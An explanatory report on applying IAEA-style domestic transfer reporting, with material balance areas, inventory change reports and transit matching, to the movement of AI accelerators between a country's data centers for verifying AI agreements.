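# Reporting the movement of AI accelerators between a country's data centers: the model of domestic nuclear material transfers

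## Why movements between sites matter for nuclear material and for accelerators

Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not turn peaceful nuclear material into weapons. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, counts 192 states where safeguards operate. Most of these states have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all nuclear material in their peaceful activities under IAEA verification. A state with such an agreement keeps accounts of its uranium, plutonium and thorium and reports changes to the agency. A movement from one plant to another counts as a change even if the material never leaves the country.

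Researchers in AI governance have proposed similar accounts for AI accelerators, the chips that do the parallel arithmetic of AI in data centers. A country could in principle report the movements of accelerators much as it reports a shipment of uranium. Nuclear material is often bulk matter, such as powder, gas or liquid, which people have to weigh and sample, always with some error. Accelerators, however, are separate items that people can count, and each one can carry a serial number.

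### The accounts behind nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists what the agency tries to detect under a comprehensive safeguards agreement: any diversion of the material a state has declared, any undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and any undeclared material or activity elsewhere in the country. Diversion means removing material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so unexplained missing material is a problem even if inspectors find no bomb program.

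Operators of reactors, fuel plants and stores keep records and prepare accounting reports. They send the reports to the state authority, a national body that should be independent of the operators, and that authority forwards them to the IAEA. The IAEA compares the reports with the operators' records and with what its inspectors find on site.

All of this depends on dividing the country into material balance areas, which are bounded spaces for which somebody can determine the stock inside and every transfer in or out. An area is usually a whole facility, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), though large and complicated plants may contain several. The state must report the change to the IAEA if a drum crosses an area's boundary, but not if workers move it within the area.

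These reports list material by batch, a quantity that the accounts treat as one unit because a single set of specifications or measurements describes it. Forty identical fuel assemblies (the bundles of fuel rods that go into a reactor) could enter the accounts as one batch or as forty separate batches.

Suppose a fuel store held 160 assemblies at its last full count. Since then 40 have arrived and 24 have left. The book inventory, meaning what should be present, is 160 + 40 − 24 = 176. The physical inventory is what the staff find when they count again. If they find 176, the accounts balance. If they find 170, either six assemblies are missing or somebody has made a mistake, and the store has to explain the difference. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *§ 75.22 Accounting records* requires operators to record all inventory changes for each IAEA material balance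 area, so that anyone with the records can work out the book inventory at any time.

Nuclear safeguards rely on paperwork mainly because inspectors cannot visit sites very often. For 2024 the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and smaller locations. That averages a little over two per site, and the agency does not spread its effort evenly. Equipment covers some of the time between visits. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). For much of the remaining time, the agency depends on what states report.

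### Bulk matter and countable items

The fuel store is easy to account for because it holds discrete items. Accounting is harder at a plant that turns uranium powder into fuel. Some powder sticks to the equipment, and scales and laboratory tests have errors, so the book and physical inventories almost never agree. The IAEA expects a uranium fuel fabrication plant to close its material balance with an uncertainty of about 0.3 percent (one standard deviation).

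At a large plant where the material balance covers 500 tonnes of uranium, a measurement error of 0.3 percent is 1.5 tonnes. At an enrichment of 4 percent, that much uranium contains 60 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a weapon. The IAEA's "significant quantity" for uranium of this kind, roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Ordinary measurement error at an honest plant can therefore be nearly as large as the diversion inspectors are trying to detect, which is why much of safeguards practice is statistics.

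In areas that hold only items, the book and physical inventories are expected to match, and any difference calls for investigation. Stores of reactor fuel and most reactors are areas of this kind. They are the right comparison for a data center, unlike the reprocessing plants and enrichment halls that people tend to associate with safeguards.

However, counting shows only that an object is there, not that it is the right object. The IAEA lists dummy fuel assemblies among the ways a state might hide a diversion, and an empty accelerator casing with a convincing label would serve the same purpose. A second problem is that the IAEA defines an item facility as one where each item stays unaltered while it is there. Fuel assemblies mostly meet that condition, but computer hardware often does not, because technicians open it and swap parts.

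### From chip to data center

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes its definition of an AI chip from US export controls, which classify chips by total performance, by performance relative to size, or by whether the maker markets them for data centers. Its examples are Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPUs.

The manufacturer mounts each accelerator on a board or module, and several of these go into a server, which is a computer in a metal case with its own processors, memory and network connections. An H100 server commonly holds eight accelerators. Servers slide into racks, which are cabinets somewhat taller than a person. Some newer systems are designed as a whole rack, such as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 accelerators so closely that they work almost as a single machine. A cluster is a group of racks that can share one job over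 a fast network, and it may contain from a few dozen to many thousands of accelerators. The data center is the building, or part of a building, that houses all this equipment, along with its power supply and cooling.

What counts as having moved depends on the level. A technician may remove one faulty module, while a company that closes a hall may send whole racks to another site. Modules, servers and racks are physical objects that a manufacturer can number. A cluster is defined partly by cabling and software, so its owner can redraw it without moving anything, which makes it a poor accounting area. The data center is a better one because it has walls and doors, and people can see what goes in and out. If it took the place of the material balance area, staff could rearrange servers inside the building freely. A transfer report, which states that accelerators have left one declared data center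 or arrived at another, would be due only when hardware entered or left the building.

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centers in the world, of which probably only a small fraction house AI chips, but someone would still have to establish which ones.

### Why a state might have to declare its accelerators

Governments might one day agree to limit some kinds of AI development, for instance by capping the computation used to train a single model. A national law could set the same cap. In either case, someone has to check compliance, and hardware is easier to check from outside than software because frontier training needs specialized chips, few companies make them, and they have to be kept somewhere. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can be confident that no covert, dangerous development is under way if they can account for nearly all AI chips and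 verify that those chips are being used for something else.

Scher and Thiergart's simplest scheme needs no new technology. Countries declare the data centers that house AI chips, count the chips, and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the expected chips is present. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that routine inspections may be too infrequent to catch chips that someone moves and uses between visits, so they propose security cameras and controls at the perimeter. They also discuss chips that could attest their own location, but in 2024 they thought these would take at least two more years.

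Movement also disrupts the other half of the check, which covers what the chips are doing. In compute accounting, a data center shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) left for a forbidden training run. The calculation starts from the number of chips on the site, so if 1,000 accelerators drop out of the accounts for 30 days, 720,000 chip-hours drop out too. The missing chips don't need to end up at one large site, because distributed training methods could let a number of modest data centers, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, carry out a large run together.

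### Two correct totals and a thousand missing chips

Inspectors can count the accelerators at each site and add up the totals only if none move between the counts. Suppose a state declares 8,000 accelerators at each of two sites, North and South, but has taken 1,000 from South and installed them in an undeclared building. If inspectors visit North on Monday and South on Thursday, the state can move 1,000 accelerators from North to South between the visits, and both counts will match the declaration.

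| | Really at North | Really at South | Undeclared building | Inspectors find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 at North |
| Wednesday, after a night of trucking | 7,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | no visit |
| Thursday | 7,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 at South |

Both counts match the declaration. However, the inspectors counted 16,000 accelerators, while the two sites together hold only 15,000. They counted 1,000 accelerators twice because these were moved from one site to the other between the inspections.

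This example raises two concerns: removal and borrowing. Removing items to an undeclared site creates a gap, and the state can hide it by borrowing, which means moving items in from another site while inspectors count. The IAEA uses the term "borrowing" for the same practice with nuclear material. It can respond by inspecting two or more facilities at the same time, or nearly so. At fuel fabrication plants, it can instead make random visits at short notice and check what it finds against operating data that the operator has been submitting in near real time.

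An unreported transfer can also make an honest company look like it is hiding something. Suppose there is no secret building and each site holds 8,000 accelerators. On Wednesday the owner sends 1,000 of them from South to North for an ordinary business reason. On Thursday the inspectors find only 7,000 at South, which looks like a theft. A transfer report would immediately explain the shortfall. It would lower South's book inventory to 7,000, matching the inspectors' count, and raise North's to 9,000, which they can test on their next visit.

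If the cheating state must report transfers, it risks exposure either way. If it reports Wednesday's transfer, South's book inventory rises to 9,000 and Thursday's count comes out 1,000 short. If it doesn't, North has 7,000 accelerators against a book inventory of 8,000 until the trucks return, and a surprise visit or a camera at the gate could expose that. Serial numbers that are hard to fake would make cheating harder still, because the inspector at South would be reading numbers that belong on North's list. A transfer report is only a statement by the party under suspicion, so it is worth very little unless somebody may come and count the accelerators.

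Reporting movements helps least against removal when a state hides the destination, because the state will not report deliveries to a hidden building. The accounts can still make a shortfall at the declared site harder to explain away, and that shortfall may be the best clue anyone gets. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen AI chips to be hard to find, since from a distance they look like any other computers. They think a search for secret data centers might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but they would rather track the chips from the factory onward.

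### Two possible readers of a transfer report

The examples so far leave out who the inspectors work for, but who receives the report makes a large difference. The IAEA gives a state's accounting system two objectives. The national objective is to control nuclear material and help detect its loss or its unauthorized use or removal. The international objective is to provide a basis for the agency to apply safeguards. In the nuclear system, a single chain of reports serves both.

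With accelerators, the two could be separate. A national regulator would want to know if a company had moved hardware without permission or if a shipment had disappeared in transit. The suspect in such cases is a company or a smuggler, and the regulator can rely on the law and the police. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of this sort, in which data center operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where they are. They judge that a country could set one up in less than a year.

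An international inspectorate would have to guard against cheating by the state itself, which also runs the national regulator. A registry that satisfies a government about its own companies will do little to reassure a rival government. The inspectorate therefore needs some way to check the entries itself, and Scher and Thiergart expect the necessary access to be politically difficult. They suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Both countries are recognized nuclear-weapon states, which the comprehensive agreements were not written for. In such states the IAEA works under voluntary offer agreements and selects what to safeguard from a list of facilities that the state provides. The two governments that would matter most for accelerators have thus never accepted, for their own nuclear material,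 the full duties that the comparison takes as its model.

The question is whether movements of accelerators between a country's own data centers should be reported the way comprehensive safeguards agreements require for nuclear material. If they should, the remaining questions are who receives the reports, what unit they use, how large a movement must be before it is reported, and how soon the report is due.

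## What the safeguards rules require when nuclear material moves within a country

Governments settled these questions for nuclear material in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which people in the field call INFCIRC/153, after its document number. It is the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, and each state signs its own agreement along the same lines. Details that differ from plant to plant go into Subsidiary Arrangements, which the state negotiates with the agency.

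The state must report every batch, however small, that leaves one material balance area for another. It must file separate reports for the sending and receiving areas within 30 days after the end of the month. Which movements this covers depends on what counts as leaving an area.

### Who draws the boundaries

States do not report movements within a material balance area as transfers. They do use inventory change reports for a few changes to the material itself within an area, such as when plutonium forms in the fuel or blending changes the category of uranium.

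Under paragraph 46(b) of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA draws the boundaries of material balance areas, using design information that the state supplies about each facility. Those boundaries determine which movements are reported to the agency.

The size of an area should depend on how accurately its material balance can be closed. This favors small areas at plants that handle powder or gas, because measurement error tends to grow with the amount of material, but it does little to limit the size of a store that holds only items. The agency should also use containment and surveillance (walls, seals, cameras) to help ensure that all flows are measured, which favors boundaries with few openings.

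The IAEA may also merge several areas into one for its own accounting, even if they are at distinct sites, when it decides that this is consistent with its verification requirements. Suppose a company has fuel stores in three towns, and in one month it receives 4 batches from outside and moves 10 batches between the stores. If each store is its own area, the accounts need 4 receipts for the outside deliveries, plus a shipment and a receipt for each of the 10 internal moves, for a total of 24 entries. If the three stores form one area, the accounts need only the 4 receipts.

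Once the three stores share one set of accounts, however, the reports no longer show how much material should be in each town. This makes it easier to borrow material from one store to hide a shortage at another, unless inspectors count all three stores together or seal two of them while they count the third. An owner of several data centers would have the same reason to ask for a merger, but the risk of borrowing would give an inspectorate reason to hesitate.

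A state can also ask the agency to draw a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. This is presumably so that inspectors can balance the books for the rest of the plant by measuring what enters and leaves that area, without following the material through it. The operator gets more privacy but has more transfers to report. Under other paragraphs, the agency may require only the minimum information it needs and must protect the commercial secrets it learns.

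### What goes into the records and the reports

INFCIRC/153 distinguishes records, which the facility keeps, from reports, which the state sends to the agency. The state must make sure the facility keeps its records for at least five years.

Paragraph 57 requires the records for each inventory change to identify the material in every batch and give its "batch data", mainly its weight and, where relevant, its isotopic composition. The records must also contain the "source data", the raw measurements behind those figures, such as the weight of a compound and the concentration of uranium in it. They must account for uranium, thorium and plutonium separately. Each entry must give the date and, for a transfer, the areas the batch came from and went to.

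Paragraph 64 covers the inventory change report, which repeats most of this but omits the source data. An inspector who doubts a weight can look up the measurements at the plant, and under paragraph 69 the agency can ask the state to clarify any report. Short notes attached to the report explain the changes and describe what the plant expects to do next, especially when it plans to take a physical inventory.

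Under paragraph 63, a report is due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the material moved, so the delay depends on the date of the move. A report on a March shipment is due by 30 April, which is 60 days after a shipment on 1 March and 30 days after one on 31 March. The deadline also covers changes "established" during the month, so a plant that obtains a measurement result weeks after a delivery includes it in the report for the month in which it obtained the result.

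Paragraph 65 lets the state report changes one by one or in a periodic list. The state may combine small amounts, such as samples sent to a laboratory, and report them as a single change. But these paragraphs set no minimum weight for reporting a transfer between areas.

The thresholds in the system apply to what a state holds, not to what it ships. A state can ask the agency to exempt limited quantities from safeguards, for instance up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium in total. Countries with very little material may qualify for a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed procedures, as the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) explains. Because these limits apply to a country's total, an operator can't get around them by splitting a large load into small ones, as it could if reporting depended on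 the size of each shipment.

Under paragraph 66, the IAEA in turn sends the state a statement of book inventory for each material balance area twice a year, based on the inventory change reports it has received. This is a bit like a bank statement, and the IAEA's accounting handbook makes a similar comparison with financial accounts, though it warns of "vast differences" between the two. Unlike a bank, the IAEA does not hold what it records, so its statement can reveal only that a report went missing or that someone entered it wrongly. If the state reported a false shipment, the statement will include it.

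None of these paragraphs requires advance notice of a domestic transfer. Separate provisions require notice when material is to leave the country. The agency may learn of a move between two domestic areas only after the material has arrived.

### The lines on the form

Britain's version of the inventory change report, for example, has 45 fields in *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019), as they stood in June 2024. The UK is a recognized nuclear-weapon state, and its operators send the form to a national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The basic entries closely resemble those that other states send to the IAEA. According to ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026), amended regulations took effect in July 2026 and modernized the reporting requirements, so the present layout may differ.

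The first eight fields form a header with details such as the reporting area, the period covered, and who is responsible for the report. The other 37 describe the individual changes, and many of them are blank on most lines because they concern things like reprocessing campaigns or fuel burn-up.

Suppose a fuel plant sends 24 fresh assemblies to a reactor. Together they contain 10,800 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 4 percent. The plant is area FAB1 and the reactor is area RCT1 (both codes are made up). The main fields of the two reports would look like this:

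| Field | Fuel plant's line | Reactor's line |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting area | FAB1 | RCT1 |
| Type of change | SD (domestic shipment) | RD (domestic receipt) |
| Sending area | blank | FAB1 |
| Receiving area | RCT1 | blank |
| Date of the change | 28 March | 3 April |
| Batch name | FA-0328 | FA-0328 |
| Number of items | 24 | 24 |
| Material category | L (low enriched uranium) | L |
| Weight of uranium | 10,800,000 g | 10,800,000 g |
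| Weight of uranium-235 | 432,000 g | 432,000 g |
| Basis of the weight | M (measured in this area) | N (measured in another area) |

The reactor has to use the fuel plant's batch name, even if its own staff would label the shipment differently. Neither area may use that name again for another batch. The fuel plant must also give the reactor all the information it needs to fill in its line. Because the two lines share a batch name, a computer can match them.

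The form has no field for each assembly's serial number. An operator could make each assembly its own batch and identify it by the batch name, or refer to a shipping list in the field for supporting documents. But the operator may also report 24 assemblies on one line under one name, which shows how many there are without showing which ones.

Operators must correct mistakes on the form by sending new lines rather than overwriting old ones, so the mistake stays visible. If the reactor's operator enters 42 assemblies instead of 24, it sends a line with the code D, for deletion, that identifies the wrong line by report number and line number. It also sends a complete new line with the code A, for addition. If it forgot to report a receipt, it adds the missing line later with the code L. Reports and lines are numbered consecutively, so a missing one is easy to notice.

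The IAEA's own format follows similar principles. A state can correct an entry at any time and as often as it needs to, according to *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory guide for software developers. Each correction refers to the one before it, and the agency keeps the whole chain. One of the two formats the guide describes dates from the 80-column punched cards of the early 1970s and still allows only 99 entries per report.

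Forms like these are easy to get wrong. The notes in the British regulations, for example, refer an operator who wants to delete a line to fields 38, 39 and 43, but on the British form those fields are for comments, burn-up and reprocessing campaigns. The numbers match the form the European Union uses today, so the drafters probably adapted an earlier EU form, dropped two fields and overlooked the cross-references.

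### Fuel assemblies that travel across a month's end

The truck in the table leaves on 28 March and arrives on 3 April, dates chosen so that the departure and arrival fall in different months. Suppose the fuel plant had 90 finished assemblies on its books and the reactor had 12 fresh ones.

| Date | Entry | Fuel plant's book | Reactor's book | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | none | 90 | 12 | 102 |
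| 28 March | SD, 24 assemblies | 66 | 12 | 78 |
| 3 April | RD, 24 assemblies | 66 | 36 | 102 |

For six days, neither area's books include the 24 assemblies. The combined total for 31 March will therefore be 24 assemblies too low, and the shipment entry is the only record that accounts for the difference.

The truck left in March, so the state must report the shipment to the IAEA by 30 April. It arrived in April, so the state must report the receipt by 30 May, 63 days after the truck left. For most of May, the IAEA could have a report that 24 assemblies left the fuel plant but no report that they arrived, even though everyone had followed the rules. If the truck had arrived on 31 March, both reports would have been due on 30 April.

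An inspector who visits the reactor on 10 May can learn more than a colleague who has only the reports at headquarters, because the reactor must keep its own records current. Those records should show 36 assemblies. The inspector can compare that figure with the number of assemblies in the store, then check the fuel plant's records to confirm where the extra 24 came from.

The state authority can check for missing receipts without waiting for the IAEA, which runs its own transit matching and sends the results to the state. Cain and colleagues recommend that the authority's software flag any domestic shipment that has no matching receipt after a set time, so that someone investigates. Matching can be complicated because one shipment entry may correspond to several receipts, or several shipment entries to one receipt.

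### A cylinder that weighs less on arrival

Fuel assemblies are the easy case because the reactor's operator does not measure the uranium inside them. The operator copies the fuel plant's weights and marks them as measured elsewhere. Uranium also travels in cylinders, as the compound uranium hexafluoride, and the plant that receives a cylinder can measure the contents. Its result will rarely match the sender's exactly.

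Suppose an enrichment plant states that a cylinder contains 1,500.0 kilograms of uranium, and the fuel plant that receives it measures 1,498.8 kilograms. It would seem natural for the fuel plant to enter a receipt of 1,498.8 kilograms. Instead, it first enters a receipt of 1,500.0 kilograms, the sender's figure, and then makes a second entry for the shipper/receiver difference, with the code DI. Cain and colleagues give the formula, which is the shipper's weight minus the receiver's:

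1,500.0 − 1,498.8 = 1.2 kilograms

A positive difference reduces the receiver's book inventory. If the fuel plant had measured 1,501.2 kilograms, the difference would be −1.2 kilograms and the plant's book inventory would increase.

Suppose the enrichment plant starts with 20,000.0 kilograms of uranium on its book and the fuel plant with 8,000.0 kilograms. The entries then work out as follows:

| Entry | Enrichment plant's book (kg) | Fuel plant's book (kg) | Both together (kg) |
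|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shipment | 20,000.0 | 8,000.0 | 28,000.0 |
| SD, 1,500.0 kg | 18,500.0 | 8,000.0 | 26,500.0 |
| RD, 1,500.0 kg | 18,500.0 | 9,500.0 | 28,000.0 |
| DI, 1.2 kg | 18,500.0 | 9,498.8 | 27,998.8 |

Because the fuel plant first records the sender's figure, the shipment and the receipt agree to the gram, so a mismatch between them points to a mistake or a missing batch rather than to ordinary measurement error. The plant can also report the arrival on time if its laboratory needs another month. This method also keeps a record of the difference between the two measurements. If the fuel plant entered only its own figure, neither area's books would have an entry for the missing 1.2 kilograms.

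The separate line pays off at the next physical inventory, when the state sends a material balance report. Paragraph 67 of INFCIRC/153 sets the order of the entries. If nothing else has changed at the fuel plant, and its staff find 9,497.9 kilograms, the report runs:

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 8,000.0 |
| Increases (the receipt) | 1,500.0 |
| Ending book inventory | 9,500.0 |
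| Shipper/receiver difference | −1.2 |
| Adjusted ending book inventory | 9,498.8 |
| Ending physical inventory | 9,497.9 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.9 |

Without the adjustment, the fuel plant would seem to have lost 2.1 kilograms. Only 0.9 kilograms of that gap arose at the fuel plant. The other 1.2 kilograms is the difference between the two plants' figures for what was in the cylinder when the enrichment plant shipped it.

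A single difference of 1.2 kilograms, or 0.08 percent of the cylinder's uranium, would not cause concern. But if the fuel plant received 400 such cylinders in a year and each was short by that amount, the differences would total 480 kilograms of uranium. At 4 percent enrichment, that contains 19.2 kilograms of uranium-235, about a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity. Random errors should mostly cancel out, so a steady shortfall suggests a badly calibrated scale or something more serious, such as diversion. INFCIRC/153 therefore calls for the state's accounting system to include procedures for reviewing these differences, and inspectors may look into their causes during routine visits.

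The shipper/receiver difference code is for genuine differences between two measurements. If the enrichment plant recorded the wrong weight, it should correct its original entry. If a truck leaves with 24 fuel assemblies and arrives with 23, measurement error can't explain the difference, so the code would not resolve it, and the same would be true of a crate of accelerators that arrived with one missing.

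### When the monthly report is too slow

A missing assembly is too urgent to wait until the end of the month. Paragraph 68 requires a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident leads the state to believe that it has, or may have, lost more material than a limit set in the Subsidiary Arrangements. It also requires one if containment has unexpectedly changed so that someone could remove material without authorization. A hole in the wall of a store can therefore require a special report even if every assembly is still inside.

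This is a sensible division of labor, but it depends on somebody noticing the incident and admitting it.

### Faster rules at home

The 30-day limit applies to the state's report to the IAEA. Operators usually have to report to their own authority sooner. In the United States, a company that transfers nuclear material subject to IAEA safeguards must report the shipment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by the close of business on the next working day, and the company that receives it has 10 days to report (eCFR, *Inventory change reports*, federal rule as of July 2026).

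In the European Union, operators report to the European Commission, which runs a regional safeguards system under the Euratom treaty. The current rules are in *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced a 2005 regulation. Operators must send inventory change reports within 15 days after the end of each month. *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, as originally made, also gave British operators 15 days.

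For the 24 fuel assemblies, the deadlines would be:

| Rule | Report goes to | Shipment on 28 March | Receipt on 3 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153 | IAEA, from the state | 30 April | 30 May |
| United States | NRC, from the operator | next working day | 13 April |
| Euratom | European Commission, from the operator | 15 April | 15 May |
| Britain (as made in 2019) | ONR, from the operator | mid-April | mid-May |

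Under the American next-day rule, the regulator can learn of a shipment while the truck is still on the road and start asking questions if no receipt follows. If reports came monthly, it would usually learn of the shipment weeks after the journey ended. A state can still collect reports daily and forward them to the IAEA once a month.

The Euratom regulation is slower but fills some gaps in the model text. An operator must send a report even for a month in which nothing changed, carrying the old book inventory forward, so the Commission can tell a month without changes from a forgotten report. Operators must also keep a list of items and their locations as current as they reasonably can, which covers some movements inside an area that never appear as transfers. Carriers may accept or hand over nuclear material only against a signed and dated receipt, which documents the shipment during the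 days when it is on nobody's books.

Euratom also treats transfers between EU countries as domestic. On its 47-field form, the codes SD and RD apply to any transfer between areas within the EU, so a shipment from Germany to Sweden gets the same code as one between two German plants. Euratom requires advance notice only for exports from the EU, imports into it, and transfers between France, the one member with nuclear weapons, and other members. Individual plants may have stricter conditions.

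For exports from the EU, the regulation does set a minimum size, in "effective kilograms", which weight uranium by how useful it would be for a weapon. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the formula is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment. The 1,500-kilogram cylinder at 4 percent comes to 1,500 × 0.04² = 2.4 effective kilograms. This exceeds the limit of one effective kilogram, so an operator exporting the cylinder would have to notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing it. Splitting the shipment into smaller loads would not avoid this requirement, because the limit also applies to the total that an installation sends to the same country in any 12 months.

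## How well reported shipments and receipts match

The IAEA tries to pair each reported shipment with its receipt, a process called transit matching. A shipment without a matching receipt could mean that material has disappeared, or only that a clerk used the wrong batch name.

The best public figures come from *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. At the time, the IAEA received reports of about 900,000 nuclear material transactions a year, about 500,000 of them domestic or foreign transfers. Its software could automatically match about 95 percent of the domestic transfers but only 25 percent of the foreign ones. IAEA staff had to work on the rest.

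### Where the figures come from

Gilligan and colleagues give these numbers as background and do not explain how they were calculated. Their own study was a two-day meeting in February 2016 with ten invited participants from the United States, Japan, Canada, Euratom and the IAEA. The participants described how they report transfers, then split into two groups that each worked through four cases about an invented state called Neptune. In one case, Neptune reports an export to a foreign facility that has already shut down. In another, it reports an export and learns two weeks later that the ship broke down and returned without delivering anything.

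A meeting like this is a good way to find out what goes wrong, but not how often each problem occurs. The 95 percent is also an average, so a few careless states could account for most of the failures.

The meeting followed up a 2013 Oak Ridge study. *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker, 2014) summarizes that study, in which the laboratory worked with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, staff of the US national database of nuclear material, and the IAEA section that analyzes states' declarations. They examined the IAEA's matching methods and the time and effort they required. The previous extensive study of the subject was by a consulting group for the IAEA in 1984.

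Neither percentage shows how much work is left for people. Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Safeguards Use Cases for Blockchain Applications*, a study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, cite the 2013 research for a useful third number: about 25 percent of reports needed matching by hand. If that share applies to the 500,000 transfers, and *f* is the fraction of transfers that are foreign, then

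0.05 × (1 − *f*) + 0.75 × *f* = 0.25

which gives *f* ≈ 0.29. The yearly workload would then look roughly like this:

| | Transfers | Matched by software | Left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 357,000 | 339,000 | 18,000 |
| Foreign | 143,000 | 36,000 | 107,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 375,000 | 125,000 |

This estimate is rough because its inputs come from different years and may not count quite the same things. But it suggests that even with a 95 percent success rate, somebody has to resolve about 50 domestic transfers a day.

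Staff seem to match most of these records. Frazar and colleagues report that 3,000 to 4,000 records remained unmatched each quarter as of 2014, compared with the roughly 31,000 per quarter that the estimate leaves for staff. It isn't clear whether the unmatched records were all new or included an older backlog.

No newer match rate seems to be public. Pacific Northwest's reports from 2018 and 2019 repeat the 95 and 25 percent figures. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a restricted document that later appeared on a law blog, covers late and missing accounting reports. Among states with comprehensive agreements and no small quantities protocol, the number that failed to send all required reports had fallen for three years in a row. But in 20 states with at least one safeguarded facility, the state authority had only a limited ability to check operators' data before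 passing it on.

Gilligan and colleagues recommended that the annual report include matching statistics and list unmatched transfers by country, to give governments a reason to care about them. A regulator starting a system for accelerators could publish such figures from the first year, which would be much easier than reconstructing them later.

### Why domestic transfers match more often

The shipment and receipt entries for a domestic transfer both pass through one state authority, which can compare them before the IAEA sees either. Finland's regulator does this with a script that its staff run by hand, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. The script works only when both entries are domestic.

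A foreign transfer involves two authorities, which may use different reporting formats. Nuclear-weapon states report much of their trade under a voluntary arrangement called INFCIRC/207, so the shipper may report a transfer when the receiver does not. The arrangement also does not require all the data that the software uses. Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues (2018), in *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics*, count more than 380,000 metric tons of nuclear material that the United States has exported since the mid-1950s, and describe transit matching as central to confirming that exports arrive.

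These differences probably explain much of the gap between 95 and 25 percent, although nobody has published a breakdown by cause. They also suggest that a national register of accelerators would be easier to run than an international one, even if rival governments trusted each other.

Domestic matching can still fail in several ways. The receiver may not know the sender's batch name, or may use its own. Two plants in the same country may describe the same material with different codes. The receiver may split one shipment into several batches, or combine several shipments into one batch. A late receipt cannot be distinguished from a missing one until it arrives.

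Gilligan and colleagues concluded that inaccurate reports hindered the IAEA's matching of shipments and receipts more than late reports did. A shorter deadline would therefore not have fixed the main problem, because reporting sooner does not correct errors such as a wrong batch name.

One simple possible remedy is to link batch names to the identification numbers that uranium cylinders already have, which the IAEA does not require in the reports. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) proposed this in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*. The software could then match on the cylinder numbers when the batch names differ.

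### How staff resolve the remaining cases

The IAEA runs its matching software about every 14 days. Staff review the results and then try to match the remaining transfers by hand, except for very small amounts. The agency sends states a quarterly notice on imports and a twice-yearly statement, which list the transfers that are still unmatched. The state authority can then ask the facility what happened and send the IAEA a correction or explanation.

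Suppose a fuel plant ships 24 assemblies as batch FA-0328, but the reactor reports receiving them as batch R-17. The areas, count and weight agree, so a person can see the two entries probably belong together, and the reactor can correct the batch name. If the reactor received two identical shipments that week, the count and weight would no longer distinguish them, and somebody would have to find the shipping papers.

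If a truck turns back, the destination will never report a receipt, so the case stays open until the sender corrects its own entry. Matching software can't distinguish a returned shipment from one stolen on the road.

Gilligan and colleagues warn against leaving cases open for "months, years, or even decades". Cases become harder to resolve over time, partly because the people who handled the shipment move on. They recommend that each state set up a shared email address for matching questions, so that someone still receives them after the responsible officer leaves. States at the meeting also wanted the IAEA to tell them what was wrong with each unmatched entry, so they would at least know where to start looking.

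Some states ignore the IAEA's requests for information, according to Frazar and colleagues. If a state stops reporting altogether, the IAEA has nothing to match. For example, by 3 September 2025 it had received no accounting reports from Iran for any safeguarded facility since the military attacks that June (IAEA, 2025).

### What a match proves

A match proves that two reports agree. It does not prove that the material arrived.

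Much of the agreement is by design, since the receiver reports the sender's weights and batch name. A clerk at the reactor could copy the fuel plant's entry without looking inside the truck, and the reports would match perfectly. Gilligan and colleagues say that receivers should make appropriate checks and that reports should reflect physical reality, but transit matching can't show whether anyone checked. The 95 percent figure therefore measures how consistent the paperwork is, and is very weak evidence of how many shipments arrived intact.

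Matching shipments to receipts is still useful against theft. Someone who diverts a shipment must either leave it without a matching receipt, which invites questions, or get a false receipt from the destination, where the next count should then find too few accelerators. But if one company owns both sites, it can easily produce both reports, and the count is the only independent evidence. Many transfers would probably be between data centers with the same owner.

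### The Pacific Northwest ledger

*Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt by a team at Pacific Northwest to improve matching with a blockchain, a ledger that each participant can hold a copy of. Each new block of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the previous block, so if somebody alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer agree.

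The team wrote simulated inventory change reports, initially for transfers between eight material balance areas. In some, the receiver split one shipment into several batches or combined several shipments into one. The team left out cases where a facility renames or regroups batches internally before recording them, which made the test easier than real life.

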